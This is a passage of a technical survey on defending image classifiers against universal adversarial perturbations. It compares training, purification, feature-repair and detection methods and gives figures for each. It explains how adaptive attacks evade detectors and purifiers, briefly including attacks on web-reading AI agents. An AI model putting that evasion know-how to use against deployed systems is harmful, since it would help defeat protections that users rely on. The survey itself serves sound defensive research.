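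Sharing the perturbation made a larger difference in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker wanted one pattern that would make the network output the same fake street for every photograph. Mummadi and colleagues trained one model with ordinary adversarial training and another with shared perturbations. The two had similar clean performance, a little below the undefended network's. The attack needed 19.9 brightness steps on the undefended network, 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training.

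Shared and ordinary adversarial training both took 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so sharing the perturbation added no time. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say that shared training takes 20 times as long as normal training. That seems too high for these experiments, which used four or five attack steps per batch and so should take five or six times as long by the survey's own rule.

### One pattern for each class

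A single UAP harms some classes much more than others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a UAP to CIFAR-10 test images and found that a ResNet-18's accuracy fell on every class except "bird". UAPs tend to contain features of one particular class, so accuracy on images of that class may fall little. Training against one such pattern is therefore uneven across classes, and after universal adversarial training the network remained noticeably weaker on birds, cats, deer and dogs than on the other classes.

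Their remedy is to keep a separate pattern v_c for each class c. During training, each image receives the pattern for its true class, and one gradient computation updates the weights and all the patterns. A real attacker couldn't use this scheme on unseen images, since it requires the correct label in advance. As a training adversary it falls between the shared and the input-specific attacker:

max over v of E[L(x + v)] ≤ Σ P(c) · max over v_c of E[L(x + v_c) | class c] ≤ E[max over v of L(x + v)].

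In effect this is shared training with the groups chosen by class, plus the persistent patterns of universal adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained this way scored 94.9% on clean images and 94.8% under a UAP. Benz and colleagues call it almost immune, but the small loss could also mean that their attack was too weak. It left an undefended wide network at 20.2%, while Shafahi and colleagues brought a similar one down to 9.2%. The comparison with their own version of universal adversarial training, which kept 89.8% under the same attack, is more reliable.

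Class-wise patterns help less when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy under attack from 71.8% to 74.0%, compared with a five-point gain on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues didn't test more than 100 classes, and the method would be awkward to apply to the full ImageNet, which has 1,000. A random batch of 256 images contains fewer than a quarter of those classes, usually with one image each, so each batch would leave most patterns unchanged and usually adapt the rest to a single image.

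### Remembering past attacks

The methods above train only against current patterns, so a network could lose its resistance to an old pattern as it learns to resist a new one. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues guard against this in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) with fictitious play, a method for solving two-player games. In each round, the attacker finds the pattern that does the most damage on average to all the classifiers trained so far, and the defender trains a new classifier to do well on average against all the patterns found so far. After training, the defender picks one of the stored classifiers at random for each decision.

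Storing every classifier takes too much memory, so the practical version keeps a single network and stores only the patterns, each the size of one image. It trains the network for 5,000 or 10,000 steps on images carrying the stored patterns, computes a new UAP against the result, adds it to the store and repeats. The formula that lets one network replace all the earlier ones gives most of the weight to the oldest data. With two patterns in the store, clean images get 71% of the weight, the first pattern 21% and the second 8%. The newest pattern's share falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of rounds, although that pattern exposes the current network's weakness.

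Pérolat and colleagues used budgets of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 24/255 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They always tested with a pattern the network hadn't trained on. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack nearly matched clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fictitious play beat ordinary adversarial training on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Ordinary adversarial training gave no robustness there, which they attribute to the unusually large budget. Fictitious play also improved resistance to adversarial patches, which cover part of the image instead of changing all of it slightly.

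Mummadi and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their version of fictitious play ran for 45 epochs, added one new pattern per epoch, chose evenly among all stored patterns, and took 3,840 seconds per epoch. Ordinary adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a twentieth of the time. They didn't copy the original set-up exactly, but their trade-off for fictitious play was similar to the published one. The disagreement is mostly about the baseline. Mummadi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of budget and σ for ordinary adversarial training, and one network trained on changes of only 4/255 withstood UAPs of up to 38 steps before its error rate reached 75%. That result is hard to reconcile with the original finding of no robustness at 16 steps. Shafahi and colleagues and Benz and colleagues also found strong UAP robustness in such networks, though at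 8/255, so the original baseline probably understates what ordinary adversarial training can do.

### Repairing a finished network

Many defenders download a trained network and have neither the full training set nor the time to retrain it from scratch. Democratic Training (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025, *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*) fine-tunes such a network on clean images amounting to at most 5% of its training set.

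The method came from Sun and colleagues' finding that adding a targeted UAP lowers the entropy of a hidden layer's activations, especially in deep layers. The softmax function first converts the activations of the layer's neurons for one image into positive numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Their entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is high when many neurons share the activity and low when a few dominate. For four equal neurons, H is log 4, or about 1.39. If one neuron has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, H is about 0.17. On ResNet-50, the entropy fell from 7.1 for clean images to 5.6 with the UAP added. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few strong features of the UAP outweigh the many features of the image, which is why the method's name includes "democratic".

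The repair works like this:

1. For each clean image in a batch, take several gradient steps that lower the entropy of a chosen deep layer, and keep the change within the budget.
2. Compute the classification loss on these low-entropy images and on the clean ones, both with the correct labels.
3. Update the weights to reduce α times the first loss plus 1 − α times the second.

The defender never computes a UAP and doesn't need to guess the attacker's target. Across seven networks and five datasets, the repair took 7 to 36 minutes on one graphics card and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It reduced the average targeted fooling rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%.

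However, these headline figures seem to come from UAPs made for the networks before repair. Sun and colleagues also computed new patterns against six of the repaired networks. The average targeted fooling rate rose to 23.6%, with individual networks ranging from 5.8% (GoogLeNet) to 40.9% (a ShuffleNet). Average accuracy under attack was 48.6%, compared with 66.5% for the same six networks under the old patterns. The repaired networks are still much more robust than the originals, but the new attack succeeds about nine times as often as the old one. Anyone using the method should expect results like those for the new patterns.

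The team also tried an attacker who knows about the entropy measure and keeps it normal. On the undefended ResNet-50, one such pattern had an entropy of 7.07, almost the clean value, and still made the network predict the target label 75.9% of the time. So low entropy accompanies most targeted UAPs but isn't necessary for one to work. Against the repaired network, these patterns succeeded 0.1% of the time or less. But they too were probably made on the unrepaired network, because the version with no entropy term succeeded only 0.1% of the time, whereas a pattern computed on the repaired ResNet-50 succeeded 11.5% of the time. A real test of the method would need an attack that controls entropy and is computed on the repaired network.

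Untargeted UAPs change the entropy less, and the repair is less effective against them. It reduced the average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate on VGG-19 was still 55.9%.

Sun and colleagues report that their method, Democratic Training, beats adversarial fine-tuning. With the same small set of images and the same number of attack steps, fine-tuning on untargeted PGD images reached only 29.5% accuracy under attack and lost 16.8 points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on ten precomputed UAPs aimed at the right target reached 47.6% with no clean loss. These comparisons are fair when little data is available, but they are weak evidence about adversarial training on a full dataset. TRADES, a form of per-image adversarial training, had higher accuracy under attack than Democratic Training, at 81.6%, but lost 11 points of clean accuracy.

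### Penalising sensitivity

Another approach trains without an attacker and penalises the network for reacting strongly to small changes. For a small v, the network's output changes by about J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. The length of this change is at most ‖J(x)‖ times the length of v, so if the Jacobians are small across the data, a small shared perturbation has little effect on the outputs. Jacobian regularisation adds λ‖J(x)‖ to the training loss, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper bounds of this kind for UAPs and reports up to four times the robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, on small LeNet networks that classify greyscale digits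 and clothes. Computing the full Jacobian for every image would be slow, but a single random projection of it gives a good enough estimate, according to work by Hoffman and colleagues that *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes. This adds roughly one gradient computation per batch. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues later combined the penalty with ensembles of networks to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness, in *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*. The linear approximation gets worse as v grows, so good results at small budgets may not carry over to 10/255 on large photographs.

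### The price in clean accuracy

The next table shows results similar enough to compare. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a UAP. The budget is 8/255 except in the AlexNet row, where it is 10/255. Rows from different teams also use different attacks, so comparisons are reliable only within a row.

| Dataset and network | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Universal adversarial training | Class-wise patterns |
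|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Shafahi and colleagues) | 95.2 / 9.2 | 87.3 / 86.1 | 93.5 / 91.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Benz and colleagues) | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Benz and colleagues) | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet (Benz and colleagues) | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
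| Ten ImageNet classes, wide ResNet-50 (Benz and colleagues) | 97.6 / 49.6 | – | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (Shafahi and colleagues) | 56.4 / 3.9 | – | 49.5 / 42.0 | – |
| Training time relative to normal | 1 | about 8 | about 2, or 1 for the cheap version | about 1 |

Shared adversarial training is missing from the table because its paper reports the perturbation budget at a fixed error rate. Democratic Training is missing because its main tests used targeted patterns generated before the repair. Its closest result to the AlexNet row is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 10/255, where accuracy was about 71% on clean images and 48.0% under a new targeted UAP.

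After ordinary adversarial training, a UAP lowers a classifier's accuracy by only about a point in most rows. However, the training itself lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 21 on CIFAR-100. Universal adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, and it gives higher accuracy under attack. This is the main practical argument for defending against only the weaker attacker, who uses UAPs, when the defender faces no other.

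It is less clear whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Jetley and colleagues, which found that the directions in which a classifier is vulnerable are also directions it uses to classify correctly. Jetley and colleagues suggested that any gain in robustness must therefore reduce accuracy. The results of Mummadi and colleagues are evidence against the strict version of this claim. The robustness of one of their CIFAR-10 networks rose from 14.9 to 22.7 steps while its clean accuracy stayed level, at 93.4% against 93.3%. On the ImageNet subset, robustness rose from 8.4 to 14.9 steps and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Some robustness therefore seems possible with almost no loss of accuracy, at least for networks that have had no defence. Further gains can bring larger losses. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with s = 64 and σ = 0.7, raising the training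 budget from 14 to 26 steps lowered clean accuracy by six points and increased robustness by fewer than seven steps.

### When ordinary adversarial training is the better choice

Ordinary adversarial training is the better defence whenever an attacker might see the image before choosing the perturbation. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the network trained on per-image attacks kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, while the one trained on a shared perturbation kept 17.2%. Similarly, for the segmentation networks, the input-specific attack needed 11 brightness steps to impose the fake street after ordinary training but only 5.9 after shared training, even though the network with shared training was far more robust to UAPs. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' explanation for the gap between the two kinds of robustness, since shared training gives a network little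 exposure to perturbations that erase existing structure.

It is also a reasonable choice when the budget is small and clean accuracy matters less, or when someone has already published an adversarially trained network for the task, which gives the defender UAP robustness without further training. TRADES's 81.6% average in a 2025 comparison shows how much protection this can give.

Per-image defences may not be an option at the larger budgets common in UAP work. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no ImageNet model could resist untargeted per-image attacks at 10/255, and they trained against shared patterns partly for that reason. Per-image defences may have improved since then, so a defender should measure a current robust model's accuracy under a UAP at the expected budget before ruling it out.

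Publishing a universally trained network can help attackers fool other networks. Shafahi and colleagues used several CIFAR-10 networks as substitutes for making input-specific attacks, and the universally trained one produced the most effective attacks. Images made on it cut an undefended network's accuracy to 22.0%, compared with 77.4% for images made on the per-image adversarially trained network.

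### How trained robustness fails

Training against a weak adversary can produce a network that only looks robust. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on per-image perturbations from a single large gradient step. Its accuracy was 95.2% on images attacked with the same method and 91.4% on clean images, a gap that should raise suspicion. A UAP reduced its accuracy to 51.0%, and the 20-step attack reduced it to zero. Universal adversarial training also takes a single step per batch, but its steps accumulate in the stored v, which may be why it avoids this failure.

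Robustness can also fade beyond the training budget. Sun and colleagues repaired ResNet-50 at 10/255 and found that its accuracy was 69.9% against UAPs of size 5/255, 61.7% at 10/255 and 36.4% at 15/255. They emphasise that the targeted fooling rate at 15/255 was only 11.5%, but a network that is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time is of little use, even if it rarely outputs the target label. The scores of Mummadi and colleagues cover larger budgets, but they use a lenient standard, a 75% error rate. A network that reaches that rate at 44 steps might have lost most of its useful accuracy by 25. A defender who needs 80% accuracy, for example, should measure the budget at which accuracy falls below 80%, and preferably plot accuracy over the whole range.

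The published scores also depend on the attacks used, and universal adversarial training and its class-wise version were tested between 2018 and 2021, before SGA and DM-UAP. On undefended networks with 10,000 fitting images, these newer attacks beat standard gradient ascent by only a few points, so the old scores may still be roughly accurate. But defended networks could behave differently, and the first result worth retesting is the class-wise one, where the UAP reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points.

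## Cleaning the input or the internal features of a fixed classifier

Many defenders can't retrain their classifier, for example because the supplier locked its weights or a regulator approved one exact version. They can still clean each image before the classifier receives it, repair the signals inside the network, or monitor those signals and reject suspicious inputs. A UAP looks like a good target for these methods because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, so a filter can learn to recognise it.

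A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so it can have UAPs of its own. Many published defences have scores only for patterns made for the classifier without the filter, not for adaptive attacks, which optimise the pattern through both.

### A network that removes the pattern

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) introduced the first defence designed specifically for UAPs. Its Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) is a small neural network that sits in front of the classifier and turns each image into a repaired image of the same size. The PRN is trained while attached to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The loss compares the joint network's prediction with the label that the classifier alone gives to the clean version of the image. The PRN therefore learns to restore the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong,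 and doesn't need correct labels.

A PRN that saw only a few patterns might learn just those, and the original UAP algorithm is too slow to produce hundreds. For each network and each norm, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 real patterns with fooling rates of at least 80%. They kept five for testing and expanded the other 20 to a set of 250 by adding synthetic ones. For the ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is:

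1. Start from zero and add a randomly chosen real pattern, scaled to unit length and multiplied by a random positive number.
2. Repeat until the largest value in the sum reaches the budget.
3. Keep the result if its ℓ2 length is at least the average length of the real patterns.

The synthetic patterns generally fool the classifier less often than the real ones, but adding them made training converge sooner and improved the PRN.

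Repairing unperturbed images sometimes lowers accuracy by 1–2%, so the system also has a detector. The detector subtracts the PRN's output from the PRN's input to isolate what the PRN removed. It converts the result to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A support vector machine, a simple two-way classifier, then uses the sizes of these waves to classify the image as perturbed or unperturbed. The main classifier receives the repaired image if a perturbation is detected and the original image otherwise.

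Akhtar and colleagues report a success rate of up to 97.5%, which is the defended system's accuracy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images divided by the classifier's accuracy on clean images. They made the mixture by adding unseen patterns to about half of their 10,000 test images. A classifier with no defence does fairly well on this measure, because half the images are clean. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) used the same kind of score and found that undefended GoogLeNet reached 68.2% against ℓ2 patterns, the type behind the 97.5% figure. If the defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, 97.5% means that GoogLeNet keeps 95% of its clean accuracy on perturbed ones. Its clean accuracy is about 69%, so it labels about 65% of perturbed images correctly. That is a strong result, but only against patterns from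 the 2016 algorithm, which also produced the training patterns.

The PRN does much worse against other attacks. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on patterns from their method, GD-UAP, which maximises the activations in every layer. With the PRN in place, patterns from the 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on 21.4% of images, while the strongest GD-UAP pattern fooled it on 52.5%. Borkar and colleagues found that, on CaffeNet, raising the perturbation budget from 10/255 to 15/255 lowered the PRN's score on the half-clean test from 93.6% to 60.3%. Without a defence, the network scored 54.3% at 15/255.

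Akhtar and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who has the PRN. They suggested keeping it secret, and acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker with access to it can compute gradients through the whole system. Borkar and colleagues ran that attack on CaffeNet and reached a fooling rate of 87%, compared with about 90% on the undefended network, so the PRN gave almost no protection. Akhtar and colleagues had argued that stronger perturbations would be easier for their detector to catch. The 87% figure doesn't settle this, since testing it properly would require optimising the perturbation against the PRN and the detector together.

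### Compression and smoothing

Ordinary image processing needs no training and no access to the classifier. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for fine detail, where natural images have coefficients close to zero. If such a coefficient is 3 and the step size is 40, it rounds to 0. A perturbation that raises it to 15 disappears, because 15 also rounds to 0. But an attacker who knows the step size can raise the coefficient to 28, which rounds to 40, so compression enlarges the perturbation from 25 to 40.

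Reducing the bit depth, or rounding the pixel values themselves, works less well. Three bits per value give eight brightness levels, about 36 steps apart. If a perturbation raises a patch of varied pixels by 10 steps, roughly 28% of them (10/36) cross a rounding threshold, and each of these ends up 36 steps higher. The average rise is still 10 steps, so the perturbation survives as a coarser pattern.

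Smoothing replaces each pixel with a combination of its neighbours. Gaussian smoothing takes a weighted average, median smoothing takes the middle value, and bilateral smoothing averages mainly over neighbours of similar brightness, which helps preserve edges. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, also tried two more elaborate methods. Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels while penalising abrupt changes, and quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a collection of clean images.

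Mopuri and colleagues tested all of these on GoogLeNet. For each defence, the table gives clean accuracy and the fooling rates of two UAPs, one from the 2016 algorithm and one from GD-UAP with training images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, 2016 algorithm | Fooling rate, GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Three-bit values | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
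| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| Median smoothing | 51.8% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 50.5% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
| Quilting | 51.3% | 25.8% | 34.8% |
| PRN | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |

Bilateral smoothing gives the lowest fooling rate against GD-UAP but lowers clean accuracy by more than nine points. JPEG at quality 75 reduces clean accuracy by about two points, but GD-UAP still fools the classifier on most images. The classifier had not trained on smoothed or quilted images, and Mopuri and colleagues note that such training is essential for quilting and total-variation minimisation. The effect of JPEG varies by network. In Borkar and colleagues' half-clean test, it raised GoogLeNet's score from 69.1% to 83.0%, left ResNet-152's at 67.0%, and lowered CaffeNet's from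 59.6% to 55.4%. Results also depend on image resolution.

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that the success of input-specific attacks first falls as compression increases and then rises again, probably because the compression itself starts to cause misclassifications. In the same tests, even the lightest JPEG setting stopped many attacks by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label. That result is a poor guide to UAPs, which are usually as large as the perturbation limit allows.

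Neither Mopuri and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues optimised a UAP through JPEG or a smoothing filter, so their figures are upper limits on how well these defences work. Evidence from input-specific attacks suggests that the protection is much weaker when the attacker does so. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker optimised through it. With added Gaussian noise, the corresponding accuracies were 39.6% and 12.1%. Each defence lowered accuracy on clean pages by about three points. The tests covered only 60 pages, but the drops between the two kinds of attack are much larger than the uncertainty. The drop for UAPs could be smaller, because a universal attacker has less freedom than one who tailors the perturbation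 to each page. Measuring it for JPEG would take little extra work, because a tester can treat the compression as the identity when computing gradients.

Randomising the compression makes attacks harder. In *Shield*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) choose a JPEG quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each block of the image. This randomness probably hinders a universal attacker less than an input-specific one, because a UAP search already averages gradients over many images.

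### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. A purifier uses it to clean an image by first adding enough random noise to drown the perturbation, and then running the model to remove the noise. In the usual notation, the noisy image is

x_t = √a · (x + v) + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and a, a number between 0 and 1, falls as the purifier adds more noise. If a is close to 1, much of v survives. If it is too small, the noise also destroys details that the classifier needs, and the model may invent different ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely recover the original clean image. They mostly smooth the perturbation into something weaker, so some effect can remain.

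Sun and colleagues report the best direct figures for UAPs. They tested DensePure, a purifier that cleans each image several times with different random noise and takes a majority vote on the label. Under targeted UAPs, accuracy averaged 80.2%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label on only 1.0% of images. But clean accuracy fell by 12.1 points, compared with 11 for TRADES, which had slightly higher accuracy under attack and adds no computation when the classifier is in use. Sun and colleagues do not describe an attack through the purifier, so the 80.2% probably applies to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

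Purification is also slow. One pass can take up to several hundred steps, according to *NADD* (2026), and voting multiplies that number. This makes the defence hard to test, because an exact gradient has to pass back through every step. Ignoring the purifier when computing the gradient is unreliable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this shortcut is roughly right for JPEG and simple smoothing because they leave a clean image nearly unchanged, whereas a diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially.

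Stronger input-specific attacks have greatly reduced the reported robustness of DiffPure, a well-known purifier. Its developers reported 71.29% accuracy under attack, but a later evaluation found 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack with full gradients that lowered it to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test that controlled the purifier's randomness, in which robustness fell to 16.8%. The last figure is probably too pessimistic for a deployed system, because a real attacker usually can't predict the random draws, but much of the defence's strength seems to come from randomness.

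An adaptive UAP test would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. The standard attack, with 800 steps and batches of 250 images, would need 200,000 gradient computations through the purifier. An input-specific attack typically averages over many random draws for each image (*NADD* uses 20), but a universal attack could use one draw per image and average over the batch instead. The attacker would also need to do this computation only once.

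Some shared patterns survive purification even in ordinary tests. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) presents a single perturbation that photographers could add to their pictures to stop others from editing them with AI. It remained highly effective after diffusion purification, and did as well as or better than perturbations made for each image. The target was an image editor, so the result doesn't give a fooling rate for classifiers, but it shows that a purifier won't necessarily remove a pattern just because it is the same in every image.

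### Repairing features inside the network

Borkar and colleagues place the repair inside the classifier. A convolutional layer applies many filters to its input, and each filter produces a map of activations. Some filters pass on much more of a perturbation than others. If W is a filter's list of weights and r is the perturbation that reaches it, the change e in its output satisfies

‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞,

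where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This holds because the change at any point is Σ wⱼrⱼ, which is largest when every rⱼ has the full allowed size and the same sign as wⱼ. With a perturbation of 10 brightness steps, a filter whose absolute weights sum to 8 can change by up to 80 at a point, while one whose weights sum to 0.5 can change by at most 5. Borkar and colleagues therefore rank the filters in each layer by ‖W‖₁, which requires no images and no attack.

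The bound describes the worst case, so they checked whether the ranking predicts real harm. They added a UAP to 1,000 images and removed its effect from the top-ranked half of the filters in the first layer. CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 also came within two points of their clean accuracy. This suggested that repairing half the filters would be enough, but it wasn't yet a defence because it required the clean activations, which a defender doesn't have.

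The defence, selective feature regeneration, inserts a small unit after each of at most six layers. Each unit has four convolution layers and a skip connection. It replaces the activations of the top-ranked half of the filters and leaves the rest unchanged. Borkar and colleagues train only these units, on clean and perturbed images, to minimise the usual classification loss. The units can therefore learn any replacement that leads to the right label, even if it differs from the clean activation.

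The training patterns are 25 UAPs from the 2016 algorithm and 2,000 synthetic ones. Each synthetic pattern v starts at zero and is repeatedly replaced with αu + (1 − α)v, where u is one of the 25 UAPs chosen at random and α is a random number between 0 and 1, until v is at least as long as the shortest of the 25. A weighted average of patterns within the ℓ∞ budget is also within it, so this method doesn't need the separate ℓ∞ check in Akhtar and colleagues' version.

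Units with this training also worked against attacks not used in their training. The next table gives scores on the half-clean test, where 100% means no loss from the attack or the defence. The PRN was also trained on patterns from the 2016 algorithm.

| Attack | Network | No defence | PRN | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | CaffeNet | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.1% |
| NAG (generator) | CaffeNet | 67.0% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
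| Singular-vector method | CaffeNet | 81.5% | 73.2% | 91.4% |
| GAP (generator) | ResNet-152 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 92.2% |
| GD-UAP | ResNet-152 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 91.4% |
| Standard gradient ascent | ResNet-152 | 67.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |

The PRN did worse than no defence in two of the six cases. Feature regeneration helped in every case, but the scores make the remaining damage look small because half the images scored are clean. CaffeNet's 84.0% against NAG means that it kept only about 68% of its clean accuracy on perturbed images, if it lost none on the clean ones. Feature regeneration also worked better than the PRN against larger perturbations, scoring 85.4% on CaffeNet at 25/255, compared with the PRN's 52.6%. All these perturbations were made for the undefended networks, so the results are evidence that the defence carries over between attack methods, but not that it withstands an attacker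 who knows about it.

Sun and colleagues found weaker protection, with an average accuracy of 46.8% under targeted UAPs and a loss of 2.2 points on clean images. The patterns still caused many errors, but the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label only 1.1% of the time. They used a newer attack and different networks, which may explain much of the gap. They also point out that the 25 real training patterns each take more than 40 minutes to generate.

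For the adaptive test, Borkar and colleagues first trained the units further on UAPs computed against the defended network. They then gave the attacker full gradients. On CaffeNet, the 2016 algorithm reached a fooling rate of only 42% after 600 passes, compared with 87% against the PRN. On ResNet-152, standard gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 79% on clean images to 73.1%, while the undefended network fell to 27.0%. Shared adversarial training had a published accuracy of 72.7% in the same set-up, so repairing features did about as well as retraining the whole network. These are the best adaptive results for any filter discussed here, but SGA and DM-UAP did not yet exist, so the defence should be retested against them.

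A simpler defence limits the size of the features. Large universal patches, which cover part of an image, tend to produce unusually long deep feature vectors, and two methods by Yu and colleagues shorten such vectors. Sun and colleagues tested both methods against targeted UAPs that were not adapted to them. Accuracy under attack was about 15%, little better than the 12.6% they measured on average with no defence, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

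### Detecting an attack at run time

A detector only has to tell whether something is wrong with an input, not work out the right label. In *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) observed that UAPs make hidden layers unusually active, and built a detector called HyperNeuron based on this.

1. Run clean training images through the classifier and record the average activation of each filter in one chosen layer. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these averages over all the images.
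2. For a new image, express each filter's average as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the clean mean.
3. Average the highest z-scores, and flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

One layer works well for UAPs that cover the whole image. For patches, Co and colleagues use a later layer and measure the spread of each filter's activations instead of the average. The combined detector flags an image if either test does, and each test's threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

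On ResNet-50, the detector reduced the share of attacked images that were misclassified and not flagged from 80.3% to 13.5% for whole-image UAPs, and from 88.7% to 11.1% for patches. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.9% if rejected clean images count as errors. The detector added 0.86 milliseconds per image. These figures can't be compared directly with those for a repair method, because a rejected image gets no label. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could succeed by triggering the alarm on every image.

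Co and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. It penalises patterns that push a filter's average activation above its clean mean, so the search favours patterns that cause errors without raising activations that far. These patterns recovered 53% of the success that ordinary ones had on the undefended network, whereas the ordinary patterns kept only about 17% (13.5 out of 80.3) in the earlier test. An attacker must still use a less effective pattern to evade the detector, but the detector stops far fewer attacks than the earlier result suggests. The penalty's weight was fixed, so an attacker who tuned it might do better.

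A different approach treats detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the image is clean and that it is a clean image plus a UAP. The thesis *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations* develops this for targeted UAPs. The true distribution of images is unknown, so the detector models small pieces of each image with a Gaussian distribution. For a piece x with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and a small known pattern v, the evidence for an attack is approximately

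log p(x − v) − log p(x) ≈ vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When v is unknown, a generalised version of the test uses the best-fitting candidate. According to *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), this detector is more accurate than the PRN's and at least 100 times faster. It may be weaker against perturbations along directions in which natural images vary a lot, because adding v raises the score by vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which is small in those directions. An attacker who knows the model could look for such perturbations, though it isn't clear how many would also fool the classifier.

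Some detectors exploit the instability of adversarial images. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across the image and measure how uncertain the classifier becomes. Across nine standard input-specific attacks on CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was usually above 62% and reached 96.5%. Guessing would score 50% on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The method may work less well on UAPs because it assumes that an adversarial image sits close to a decision boundary. A strong targeted UAP can dominate the image's own features and make the classifier confident in the wrong label, even when the square hides part of the pattern. The method also has to run the classifier once for every position of the square.

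When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries a universal patch, and HyperNeuron catches 94.9% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5.02%, as in one of Co and colleagues' tests. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag about 95 attacked ones and 5,015 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Ordinary changes to images can cause more false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a test that applies a median filter and measures how much the network's answer changes. On one network, it separated attacked images from clean fakes almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the comparison included genuine photographs that had been JPEG-compressed, the score for the two-network system fell to 0.530. The clean images used to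 calibrate a detector should therefore include compressed, resized and badly lit ones.

### When a filter is worth using

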